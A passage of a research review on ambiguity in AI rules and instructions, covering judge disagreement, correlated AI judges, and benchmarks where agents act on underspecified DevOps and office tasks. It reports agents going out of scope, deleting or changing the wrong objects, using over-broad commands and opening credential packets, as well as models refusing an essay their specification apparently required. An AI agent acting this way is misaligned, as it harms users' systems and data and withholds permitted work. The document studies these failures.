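Rewording a rule can reduce disagreement among its readers. In one study, He and colleagues trained a small model to revise five rules so that readers would disagree less, with a penalty for changing too much of the text. The model changed the rule "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity" to a rule to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity". The rule's average entropy, which measures this disagreement, fell from 0.413 to 0.033 bits on 5,000 new conversations.

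The readers in this experiment were a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, applying each of the 12 strategies in turn, rather than the panel of five models. The choice of panel greatly affects which rules appear disputed. The equality rule, which the five models disputed most, was the most stable of all 56 when one model read it in different ways. The rules on torture and on freedom of thought had some of the lowest rates of dispute among the five models, but were among the four most disputed across the 12 strategies. One model may read a rule consistently but differently from other models. The drop to 0.033 therefore doesn't establish that different models would agree on the new wording.

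Even full agreement among readers would not show that a rule leaves little discretion. Suppose ten people say whether each of four actions would comply with an instruction. The table shows how many say yes for each action.

| Instruction | Archive on own copy | Delete on own copy | Archive on remote | Delete on remote | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do whatever you like with the old branches" | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 bits |
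| "Archive the old branches on my machine only" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| "Clean up the old branches" | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0.61 bits |

Entropy measures uncertainty about which actions an instruction permits, not how many it permits. "Do whatever you like" allows all four actions and "archive on my machine only" allows one, but both have zero entropy because it is clear which actions each allows. Researchers would also need to report how many of the different actions readers accept.

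Some of the revised rules seem to have become clearer by requiring less. The original rule on torture required responses to "discourage and oppose" it, while the revision requires only that they not "promote or condone" it. Readers can reasonably disagree about whether a soup recipe meets the original rule, since it does nothing to oppose torture, but it plainly meets the revision. The revised rules on privacy and freedom of thought likewise forbid violating these rights, where the originals required respecting them.

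Seven people checked whether the revisions had changed the meaning, and a majority saw no substantial shift in the five that He and colleagues selected. Another of their methods did much worse, turning a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". He and colleagues warn that their process makes verdicts more consistent but does not guarantee that the verdicts match the rulemaker's intent. They also accept that reasonable decision-makers sometimes want ambiguity.

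### Different responses that all comply

Both of these experiments asked readers to judge existing responses. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had twelve models write their own. They randomly paired values from a list of 3,307 that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had language models write requests in which serving one value would mean giving up some of the other. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph for it promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will "definitely" halve the company's costs.

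This produced over 300,000 distinct scenarios. Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each value in each scenario, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the researchers used it to score all twelve responses. Disagreement is the standard deviation of the scores, taken for whichever of the two values gives the larger figure:

*D* = max(SD of scores for value 1, SD of scores for value 2).

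Zhang and colleagues count a standard deviation of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. If five models score 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 on a value, the standard deviation is about 2, while scores of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 give about 0.5. More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the full specification and judged every response. A response failed if the majority found it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table shows the results for 1,000 scenarios of each type.

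| Scenarios | All five models comply | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

All five OpenAI models failed together in 9.7% of high-disagreement scenarios and 0.7% of low-disagreement ones. Five models that try different approaches have a better chance of finding one that complies, so if none does, the specification may contradict itself. For example, a user might want information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate research uses. Providing it breaks a safety rule, and refusing breaks the rule to "assume best intentions". The set of permitted responses may then be empty, but the model still has to choose which rule to break.

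The scenarios in which very different responses all complied are more useful for measuring discretion. They made up 17.9% of the scenarios with high disagreement among the OpenAI models. In one, a user asked how to build tools for self-defence. All the models refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items, but some also offered safety advice and alternatives. The judges rated all the responses as compliant.

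Zhang and colleagues treat it as a defect when two materially different responses both comply, because the specification is not detailed enough to separate a good response from a merely acceptable one. Such cases also give the most direct view of a permitted set in any of the three studies, since they show that the specification permits at least two different responses. The 76.1% of random scenarios in which all five models complied reveal much less, because the five responses may have been nearly the same.

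A researcher could apply this to agents by running several of them on the same instruction, sorting the outcomes into materially different groups, and counting the groups that readers accept. The count would be a minimum, since an action that no agent took might also be allowed, and it would be only as reliable as the readers' judgments.

### Unclear rules and unreliable readers

Zhang and colleagues' three judges often disagreed. Over 5,000 responses, a pair of judges gave the same verdict 72.3% of the time on average. That sounds respectable, but some agreement happens by chance. The judges failed about 40% of responses on average, so two judges who did so at random would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the judges achieved:

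κ = (0.723 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.42.

A kappa of 0.42 is moderate agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so the failure rates depend on how the votes are combined. If one judge's objection is enough to fail a response, the share of high-disagreement scenarios in which all five models failed rises from 9.7% to 49.4%.

Some disputes were about what the specification meant. A parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model wrote one. The judge o3 passed it because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it on the grounds that leaving out well-established theories was itself inaccurate. The verdicts were reversed in a case about how banks assess loans, where Claude 4 Sonnet passed the response and o3 failed it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice.

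Readers can also disagree because one of them misreads the rules. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) separates misreading from other causes by examining the disagreements. Three newer models, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled harmful conversations using the same detailed definitions, and 191 disagreements remained. In most of a random sample of these, each model cited a real provision, but not the same one. A human adjudicator could decide only by using an assumption from outside the definitions about how suspicious to be of the user. The smaller GPT-5.4 Nano made plainer mistakes, such as treating fictional characters as real targets. In 93% of its disagreements with Opus 4.6, Nano was the one that labelled the conversation harmful.

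Better readers remove some disagreement but not all of it, and the disagreement that remains is better evidence that the rules are vague. The panel of older, mid-sized models used by He and colleagues probably disagreed both because some models misread the rules and because the rules were vague.

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* offers a way to check each judge model's consistency before comparing it with other readers. If a judge finds that a response breaks one rule, it should also find that the response violates the set as a whole. If it finds no violation but is unsure about one rule, it should be unsure about the set. When a judge's verdicts are inconsistent, its disagreement with other readers reveals little about the rules.

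Even after screening, readers who each apply the rules consistently can disagree with one another. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes an experiment in which different models applying the same constitution agreed only 73% of the time. The experimenters concluded that principles can only be evaluated together with whoever interprets them.

### Are AI readers independent?

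Five readers who agree are good evidence that a rule is clear only if they reached their verdicts separately. Models that learned from similar text may share a misreading, just as they may share a default. Researchers have measured this on tasks with known answers by checking whether AI judges make mistakes on the same items. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

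*n*_eff = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and nine judges were worth 2.18. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of items, when independent judges would almost never have been. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels for online shops, found a correlation of 0.36, making 21 judges worth about 2.6. At that correlation no panel, however large, could be worth more than 1 ÷ 0.36, or 2.8.

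Choosing more varied judges reduces shared errors only somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding one with a new prompt. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, and that changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not eliminate shared errors.

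If the five models in He and colleagues' panel made errors as correlated as those of *SynthAVE*'s judges, they would provide about as much evidence as two independent readers. This estimate is rough because a disputed rule may have no correct reading, and so no errors to correlate. It still suggests that agreement among AI readers is weak evidence that a rule is clear. Disagreement despite similar training is stronger evidence that the rule leaves room for interpretation.

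Models from one company appear to share priorities as well as errors. Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Opus identify the values that distinguished each model's response in high-disagreement scenarios, then sorted these values into 26 categories. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, Gemini and Grok emotional depth and critical thinking, and OpenAI's models efficiency and professional excellence. Other values, such as business effectiveness, differed less clearly between companies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the differences could come from the original training text, the later alignment data or the companies' specifications.

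A panel of models from one company could make a rule look more settled than it is. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think the specification required them to write it, since it says that no topic is off limits and that the model should present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Someone who saw only the refusals might have concluded that the specification clearly forbade the essay.

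Judges can also lack independence from the models they evaluate. One of Zhang and colleagues' three judges, o3, was also among the five models evaluated, although the majority vote limited its influence. No such vote limited GPT-4o's influence in Buyl and colleagues' experiment.

### What a list of principles cannot settle

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, draws on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, to argue that some of this disagreement is unavoidable. Even a perfectly clear principle can leave open which facts of a case matter, how broadly the principle applies, and how much weight it has against others. Adding another principle to answer those questions doesn't end the problem, because somebody has to apply that one too. Since no list of principles could eliminate these judgments, Razeghi aims to make them traceable and open to criticism.

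The need for interpretation explains why discretion persists, but not why some rules leave more of it than others. In the study by He et al., five models were unanimous about the freedom of thought rule in 79% of conversations and about the equality rule in 6%. Both rules need interpreting, so that need can't explain the difference.

Razeghi also objects to the word "arbitrariness", arguing that an annotator who goes against a consensus of principles has more likely misread or ignored the text. That explanation fits annotators who were working from the principles, but the HH-RLHF annotators had no such text. Their choices show how far ordinary intuition departs from a list of principles that Buyl and colleagues applied afterwards.

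A more practical criticism concerns what researchers give the readers to judge. A dataset of fixed responses shows which response a model prefers, but not what the model would have written. Razeghi expresses the possible error as a bound. If *L* is the largest penalty for a bad response, the average penalty on the dataset and the average penalty in real use can differ by at most

2 × *L* × TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the dataset and the model give to any set of outcomes. Suppose a model answers 30% of requests with a clarifying question, and the dataset contains no such questions. TV is then at least 0.3, and the dataset reveals nothing about whether those questions were sensible.

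This applies to Buyl and colleagues' pairs and to He and colleagues' conversations, but much less to Zhang and colleagues' study, where the models wrote their own responses. It matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent's early choice changes what it faces next. An agent that archives a branch can restore it when a colleague complains, while one that has deleted the only copy faces a different problem. No fixed pair of responses would include both situations.

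## What do agents do when details are removed from an instruction?

Researchers can test how an agent handles a vague instruction by writing a complete one, removing a detail, and having the agent carry out both versions. The agent gets the same tools and files each time, and the researchers judge both runs against the same correct outcome. Any difference in the agent's behaviour must then come from the wording or from chance, and repeating the comparison over many tasks reduces the role of chance.

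In the branch example, the complete instruction might be "delete the branch login-test from my own copy of the repository". The researchers could replace "the branch login-test" with "the old one" and keep the repository the same. If the agent nearly always deletes login-test when given the complete instruction but often deletes another branch when given the vague one, the missing name caused the errors.

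ToolEmu (2023), by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, was an early test of the risks that agents take when instructions leave out details or constraints, with a language model simulating the agents' tools. Huang and colleagues note in a comparison of such tests that ToolEmu did not pair its underspecified tasks with complete versions. It could therefore show that agents took risks with vague instructions, but not how much of the risk came from the vagueness.

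### Removing a single paragraph

*Overeager Coding Agents* compared two versions of each request in 76 scenarios. The versions differed only in whether they included a block of text headed "Scope of consent", which stated what the agent was allowed to do. Three models were tested on both versions in the Claude Code harness. Without the block, the share of runs that went out of scope rose from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

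The effect was much smaller in a broader set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the style of the request, the number of files and other features. With GLM-4.6, 14.4% of runs went out of scope when nothing indicated the boundary, compared with 11.8% when the request stated it. The gap for MiniMax-M2.7 was 3.1 percentage points, and both gaps were small enough to be due to chance. The 76 scenarios were hand-picked, and their results were less stable. Without the consent block, MiniMax-M2.7 went out of scope in 21.1% of runs in one batch and 6.6% in another. Leaving out a boundary can therefore matter a lot in some tasks, but its average effect may be only a few percentage points.

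### When the target is unclear

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (July 2026) varies the wording far more systematically. Its test, UnderSpecBench, contains 69 families of tasks from DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. These include deleting stale branches, restarting a service, rolling back a release and silencing an alert. The researchers based every family on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool.

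Each family has one complete instruction written by hand and 31 variants made by substituting phrases in it. The 32 wordings combine four levels of clarity about the action, four about the target, and two levels of "blast radius", or how far the damage from a mistake would spread.

| Axis | Clearest or safest wording | Least clear or riskiest wording |
|---|---|---|
| Intent (4 levels) | States the action in full | Leaves out context and hints at a live system |
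| Target (4 levels) | Names one object | Uses a phrase such as "the old one", which fits several |
| Blast radius (2 levels) | A contained system | A shared or production system |

The agents worked in isolated containers, with no person approving their commands. After each run, a program compared the system's state before and after. A run was a safe success if the agent made only the intended change. It was wrong-target if the agent changed some other object, and over-scope if the agent did more than the task required, for example by using too broad a command. A run could be both wrong-target and over-scope.

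The table below pools five combinations of model and harness. The last three columns are shares of the runs in which the agent acted.

| Wording | Agent acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Over-scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearest target | 70.9% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Least clear target | 59.5% | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Clearest intent | 72.3% | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Least clear intent | 58.5% | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
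| Small blast radius | 65.5% | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Large blast radius | 64.0% | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

Making the target unclear reduced safe success by far the most, from 67.9% to 8.6%. Some of this drop is built into the design, because an agent told to delete "the old one" can delete the intended object only by luck or by finding a clue in the files. The share of runs in which the agents acted is more informative. It fell only from 70.9% to 59.5%, so the agents seldom treated the missing name as a reason to stop.

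The percentages cover only runs in which the agent acted, so they also depend on which agents stopped. Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 acted in 65.3% of runs with the clearest target and 36.4% with the least clear one, while OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 hardly changed (82.9% and 81.3%). The runs in which agents acted on the vaguest targets therefore came disproportionately from the least cautious system. But this can't explain most of the fall in safe success. Over all runs, calculated by multiplying each rate by the share of runs in which the agent acted, safe success still drops from about 48% to 5%, and wrong-target actions rise from about 7% to 45%.

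Unclear intent did less damage than an unclear target. The researchers think this is because an agent can often work out a loosely worded action if it knows exactly which object the user means. The intent axis is harder to interpret than the target axis, though, because its vaguer wordings also contain hints that the system is live, so a change in behaviour could come from either the vagueness or the hints.

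The most surprising result is that agents acted almost as often when the wording signalled wider damage. A careful person would presumably hesitate longer before changing a system that the whole company depends on. This result should be read with caution because the blast-radius axis has only two levels, which makes its contrast weaker than the others. Also, only the wording changed, so an agent that inspected its surroundings may have found nothing to suggest that a mistake would spread further. Some individual systems did become slightly more cautious, such as OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini, which acted in 60.0% of runs with a small blast radius and 55.0% with a large one.

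Even with the clearest targets, 31.4% of the runs that acted were over-scope, so gaps in the wording don't account for all the overreach. The rate also varied widely by kind of system. Over all runs, it was 14.4% for tasks such as closing issues and 16.0% for managing releases, but 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure. The researchers attribute the two higher rates to shared mechanisms, such as the rules that route traffic, where a change meant for one service can affect others. An agent may therefore overstep in these systems even when it has identified the right target.

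### Two ways to count violations

Depending on the system, agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, which is the range given in the paper's abstract. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%.

| System | Acted | Safe success, all runs | Violations, all runs | Violations, runs that acted | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode + Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
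| OpenCode + Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode + DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code + Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex + Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

Which system looks worst depends on whether the violation rate covers all runs or only those in which the agent acted. DeepSeek-v4 had the most violations and the most safe successes over all runs because it acted more often. When it did act, it was no more likely to cross a boundary than the more cautious systems. The rate over all runs is more useful to someone worried about accidents, because an agent that asks a question instead of acting avoids a violation. The rate among runs with an action measures how good the agents' decisions were once they chose to act, and four of the five systems were nearly equal on it.

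These rates come from a stress test and don't predict how often agents cause accidents at work. A real team would have conventions, documents and colleagues that could help an agent identify the right object, and many teams require approval for risky commands. Haiku and Codex-mini are among their developers' smaller models, so the results may not hold for the most capable agents.

### When agents stop

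Agents refused in at most 2.5% of any system's runs. When agents didn't act, they usually asked a question or stopped after producing a plan or an analysis.

How often agents asked the user a question depended on both the model and the harness. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked often in either harness, and DeepSeek-v4 almost never did. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex, its own developer's harness, as in OpenCode. In OpenCode, it instead ended 25.7% of runs with a plan, a trial run or something similar. The researchers suspect the difference arises because Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask the user, but they did not test this. If they are right, a principal could get the same model to ask more questions by changing the harness.

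Agents asked questions steadily more often as the target became less clear, but the rise was not steady as the intent became less clear. With Claude Code and Haiku, the share of runs with a question rose from 30.2% at the clearest level of intent to 33.9% and then 63.1%, but fell to 49.6% at the vaguest level, where the agent also acted more often than at the level before. A likely reason is that an agent with an unclear target has an obvious question to ask, such as which branch the user means, while an agent given a very vague intent has nothing specific to ask about. A larger blast radius raised the rate only from 42.0% to 47.1%, perhaps because an agent can recognize that an action is dangerous without knowing what information it lacks.

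### Missing goals and missing rules

AM-Bench (October 2026), by Huang and colleagues, also varies how clearly an instruction states the rules an agent must follow while working. It contains 48 tasks, such as writing a sales report, scheduling a meeting and repairing a network connection. Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, context or constraints are ambiguous or missing. Context here means the information needed to do the work, such as which data source to use.

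Huang and colleagues tested five models in each of four harnesses on seven versions of each of 48 tasks. They ran every version three times with each pair of model and harness, for a total of 20,160 runs. They scored completion and compliance separately and counted a run as successful only if it met both criteria. A run is complete if the agent produces the required result and takes the required steps, and compliant if it breaks none of the rules in the complete version.

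| Instruction | Completion | Compliance | Success | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

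Averaged across the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points but left compliance above 90%. Unclear constraints cut compliance by 73.0 points but completion by only 2.1. A principal who checks only whether the work is finished would probably miss that drop in compliance.

When the context was unclear, agents also processed about 62% more text on average than with complete instructions, probably because they had to find and compare several possible sources. This extra processing can cost the principal money even when the agent eventually fills the gap correctly.

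Completion rates for goals are low partly because nobody replied to the agents' questions, so a run counted as incomplete even when the agent sensibly stopped to ask what the user wanted. In the task that originally asks for a line count, the ambiguous version asks for "a suitable summary" of the file, while the missing-goal version names the file and lists some restrictions but asks for nothing. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at the Codex harness with the model GLM-5.3. In that analysis, 112 of the 141 missing-goal runs broke no rules but left the task unfinished, and the agent had asked for clarification in 55 of those 112. The 57.2-point fall therefore includes agents that were confused, guessed wrong or rightly waited for an answer.

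A more serious problem with the compliance figures is that the missing-constraints versions can invite the agent to break the rules they leave out. In the complete version of the meeting task, the request forbids the agent to open protected profiles and "validation packets", and the tool's description warns that the packet exposes credentials. The missing-constraints version leaves out the ban and the warning, and tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the packet is following its instructions but breaking a rule it could not see. Huang and colleagues' guidelines for writing these versions allowed such invitations, so the 4.7% compliance rate doesn't show what happens when a principal merely forgets to mention a rule. The much smaller effects in *Overeager Coding Agents* are better evidence on that, because the researchers removed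 a boundary and added nothing. However, the tasks and models were different.

The version with ambiguous constraints is more informative because the agent still had a rule to interpret. The meeting request kept a ban on "clearly credential-bearing or secret material", while the tool's description presented the packet as something used to complete the submission. Agents complied in 46.6% of these runs. They had to decide for themselves what was "clearly" secret, and they often chose to open the packet.

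The repeated runs also support the link between ambiguity and spread. With complete instructions, 18.0% of the sets of three runs contained both successes and failures. This rose to 28.9% with ambiguous goals and 28.7% with ambiguous context. With missing constraints it was zero because every run failed, so consistent results again did not mean that the instruction was clear.

A model's performance on complete instructions was a poor predictor of its performance on incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models with complete instructions, but came fourth and fifth on average across the incomplete versions. DeepSeek-v4 Pro came last with complete instructions but did best when the goal was missing. The effect of the harness also varied by model. Switching the harness from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised average success on the incomplete versions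 by 8.6 points for DeepSeek-v4 Pro and lowered it by 8.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What answers to the agents' questions could recover

Since the agents received no replies, Huang and colleagues estimated what would have happened if they had. For each run, let *C* be 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't, let *J* be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let *F* be the share of successes when the same model and harness did the same task with the complete instruction. The estimated result is

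(1 − *C*) × *J* + *C* × *F*.

A run keeps its own result unless the agent asks a question, in which case it gets the result that the agent would normally achieve with full information.

When the goal was missing, agents asked about it in 31.8% of runs. About 95% of those runs failed, while the matching runs with complete instructions succeeded about 80% of the time. Replacing the failed runs with their matching complete runs would therefore raise success by about 24 percentage points (0.318 × 0.95 × 0.80), from 12.5% to 36.6%. The gains were smaller when other details were missing.

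| Gap | Success without answers | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When agents can ask questions and get answers, a missing goal does less harm than an ambiguous one, because agents notice it more often. An ambiguous goal such as "a suitable summary" gives an agent something plausible to do, so it goes ahead without asking. Missing constraints are the hardest to fix by asking. Agents asked in only 4.9% of those runs, and their questions covered about 4% of the failures that full information could have prevented. An agent has little reason to ask about a rule if nothing suggests it exists.

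These estimates are probably optimistic because they assume that the user's answer supplies everything missing and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. They also leave out anything the agent did before asking. If it opened a file of credentials and then asked whether that was allowed, the estimate would replace the violation with the result of a run that had full information. *LHAW* avoids some of these assumptions by having a simulated user answer the agents' questions.

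AM-Bench and UnderSpecBench differ somewhat on what makes an agent ask. UnderSpecBench describes asking as mainly a property of the model. In AM-Bench, the average rate of asking varied more between harnesses (8.5% to 26.6%) than between models (6.8% to 18.2%). However, nearly all the variation between harnesses came from NullClaw, and without it the models differed more. The combination of model and harness could matter more than either alone. DeepSeek-v4 Pro asked in 47.3% of incomplete runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw. A developer therefore can't say how often a model will ask without naming the harness.

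### The assumption of one intended action

UnderSpecBench and AM-Bench both assume that the complete instruction describes what the principal wanted, and that this remains the correct outcome after the researchers remove details from the instruction. This is practical because a program can then check each run without human judgment. It is also often realistic, since people frequently have one result in mind and fail to describe it. A programmer who wanted old branches archived loses work if the agent deletes them, even if the agent interpreted the instruction reasonably.

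Scoring agents against a single correct answer can count a permitted choice as an error. Suppose that "clean up the old branches" permits four courses of action, and the researchers' correct answer is to archive the branches on the programmer's own machine. An agent that chooses evenly among the four scores 25%. One that always archives on the programmer's machine scores 100%, and one that always archives on the shared remote scores 0%, although all three have the same discretion. If a looser instruction permitted 40 courses of action, the second agent would still score 100%.

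Scores of this kind measure how often an agent's choices differ from what the principal wanted, not how much discretion the instruction leaves. If success falls after researchers remove a detail, that detail mattered to this agent, on this task, given this intention. If success doesn't fall, the instruction may still be precise, or the agent's default may happen to match the researchers' answer.

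*Coding Agents Are Guessing* acknowledges that its scoring may sometimes give an agent no credit for a defensible alternative, but how often this happens is unknown. The closest evidence comes from *Overeager Coding Agents*, in which two people reviewed 50 runs. Automatic rules had flagged 25 of the runs as out of scope, and the reviewers upheld 19 of those verdicts. The paper traces the six rejected verdicts to one kind of scenario with a faulty rule, which suggests that the other rules were sound. But the reviewers could see the automatic verdicts before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree.

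Removing a detail can also produce a different instruction that is still clear. If "find me all users between the age of 18-34" loses its age range, an agent that lists every user has done what it was told. *LHAW* screens out such cases, which made up 18 of the 233 candidates in one of its sets.

Whether it is fair to blame an agent for breaking an unstated rule seems to depend on whether the agent could have known about the rule. It seems fair to blame an agent for deleting the only copy of somebody's work even if nobody told it not to, but less fair to blame it for opening a packet that its instructions invited it to use. The common law draws a similar line for human agents, based on what a reasonable agent would gather from the situation.

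*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) applies a standard close to this one. It uses 205 scenarios in which a user makes a simple request but leaves some requirements unsaid. For example, someone who asks an agent to "delete old documents to free up space" presumably doesn't mean current projects or files without a backup. Two independent experts checked that an agent could discover each scenario's requirements by exploring its surroundings, and that users in general would share them. One language model simulates the surroundings, as in ToolEmu, and another judges whether the agent met the requirements.

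The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed, so this result doesn't show how often GPT-5.2-pro fails on ordinary requests. Failures in these scenarios are still easier to interpret than failures in AM-Bench. An agent that deletes a file without checking for a backup, for example, has missed something that it could have found and that most people would expect it to look for.

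Researchers could keep the advantages of the removal design and still learn which actions the shortened instruction permits by having people who see only that instruction judge each outcome. The results would then fall into three groups: the intended action, other permitted actions, and actions that the instruction ruled out. The agent that chose evenly among four ways to clean up the branches would score 25%, 75% and 0%, instead of failing three times out of four. Runs in which the agent asked which way the programmer preferred would need a separate category, since both tests currently record them as unfinished work.

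## How much do the open choices matter, and do agents ask about them?

An error count gives the same weight to picking the wrong file format as to deleting the wrong database. Decision theorists account for the stakes with the value of information, which is how much better a decision is likely to turn out if the decision-maker learns something first. For an instruction, this is the principal's expected result if the agent knew what the principal meant, minus the expected result of the agent's best action without knowing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents should ask questions, traces the idea to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

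### What an answer is worth

Suppose an instruction has two readings, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The agent can act on either reading or do nothing, which is worth 0. In one task the readings differ on which database to delete, and in another on which file format to use.

| | Database to delete | File format |
|---|---|---|
| Right choice | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong choice | −100 | 8 |
| Expected result of acting on the likelier reading | −23 | 9.4 |
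| Best expected result without asking | 0 (do nothing) | 9.4 |
| Result after asking | 10 | 10 |
| Value of asking | 10 | 0.6 |
| Entropy of the readings | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits |

The two instructions are equally ambiguous, but an answer is worth about 17 times as much for the first. If a question takes 1 unit of the principal's time and attention, the agent should ask about the database and guess the format.

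In general, if *p*(*r*) is the probability of reading *r*, and *U*(*a*, *r*) is what action *a* is worth to the principal under that reading, the value of a full answer is

Σ_*r* *p*(*r*) × max_*a* *U*(*a*, *r*) − max_*a* Σ_*r* *p*(*r*) × *U*(*a*, *r*).

The agent picks the best action for each reading in the first term, but must pick one action for all readings in the second. If the same action is best under every reading, the two terms are equal and the answer has no value.

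A rule based only on confidence can get both tasks wrong. Suppose the agent asks whenever it is less than 90% sure, and it is 95% sure which database the principal means and 70% sure about the format. It will ask about the format, where the answer is worth 0.6, and go ahead with the deletion without asking, where the answer is still worth 5.5.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned the calculation into a rule for agents. A language model estimates how likely each possible intention is, then simulates answers to several candidate questions and revises its estimates after each one. The agent asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds a fixed penalty for asking, and otherwise acts. In one test, the agent had to guess an animal, worth 1 point, or diagnose a patient's illness, worth 10. With the same penalty per question, it kept asking for longer about the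 patient.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 points per question, this rule scored 5.01 across the two games, while the best of the simpler, hand-tuned rules scored 3.65. But when the penalty was 0.20 points, the rule scored −0.96, worse than the 0 an agent would have scored by never asking. The rule therefore overvalued questions at the higher penalty, perhaps because the model's probabilities were wrong. Dong and colleagues found the model's confidence less reliable for diagnoses than for animals.

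Probabilities are not essential. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, used 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which an "operator" knows facts that are missing from the request and the records. Software computes how badly the safest plan could turn out if the agent doesn't know whether a given fact holds:

Δ = min over plans of max(loss if the fact does not hold, loss if it does).

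The loss is scaled so that it is 0 for the best plan and 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. Without that scaling, the same calculation gives 10 for the database and 2 for the file format.

A fact can lower the principal's profit and still not be worth a question. In one task, about blending sweets, two ingredient prices in the records were out of date. The true price of glucose syrup cut the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stayed the same, so Δ was 0. The true price of maltose changed the best blend, and its Δ was 0.093.

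The value of an answer also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task about door-to-door rides, one missing fact was that a vehicle had to return earlier than the records showed. This fact had a Δ of 0.353 for an agent that knew only the records, but 0.007 for an agent that knew all the other missing facts. Another missing fact, a 25-minute limit on each ride, had a Δ of 0 for the first agent and 0.141 for the second. So adding up the stakes of each gap does not give the stakes of the whole instruction.

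### Testing whether a missing detail matters

Few instructions come with a mathematical model of what the principal wants, so *LHAW* (February 2026), from the company Scale AI, tests which details matter. A language model splits a long task's instruction into details about its goal, constraints, inputs (such as which file to use) and context. For each detail, the model rates how badly a wrong value would damage the result and how easily an agent could guess the right one, scoring each as 0, 0.5 or 1. A detail's priority is its damage score multiplied by one minus its guessability score.

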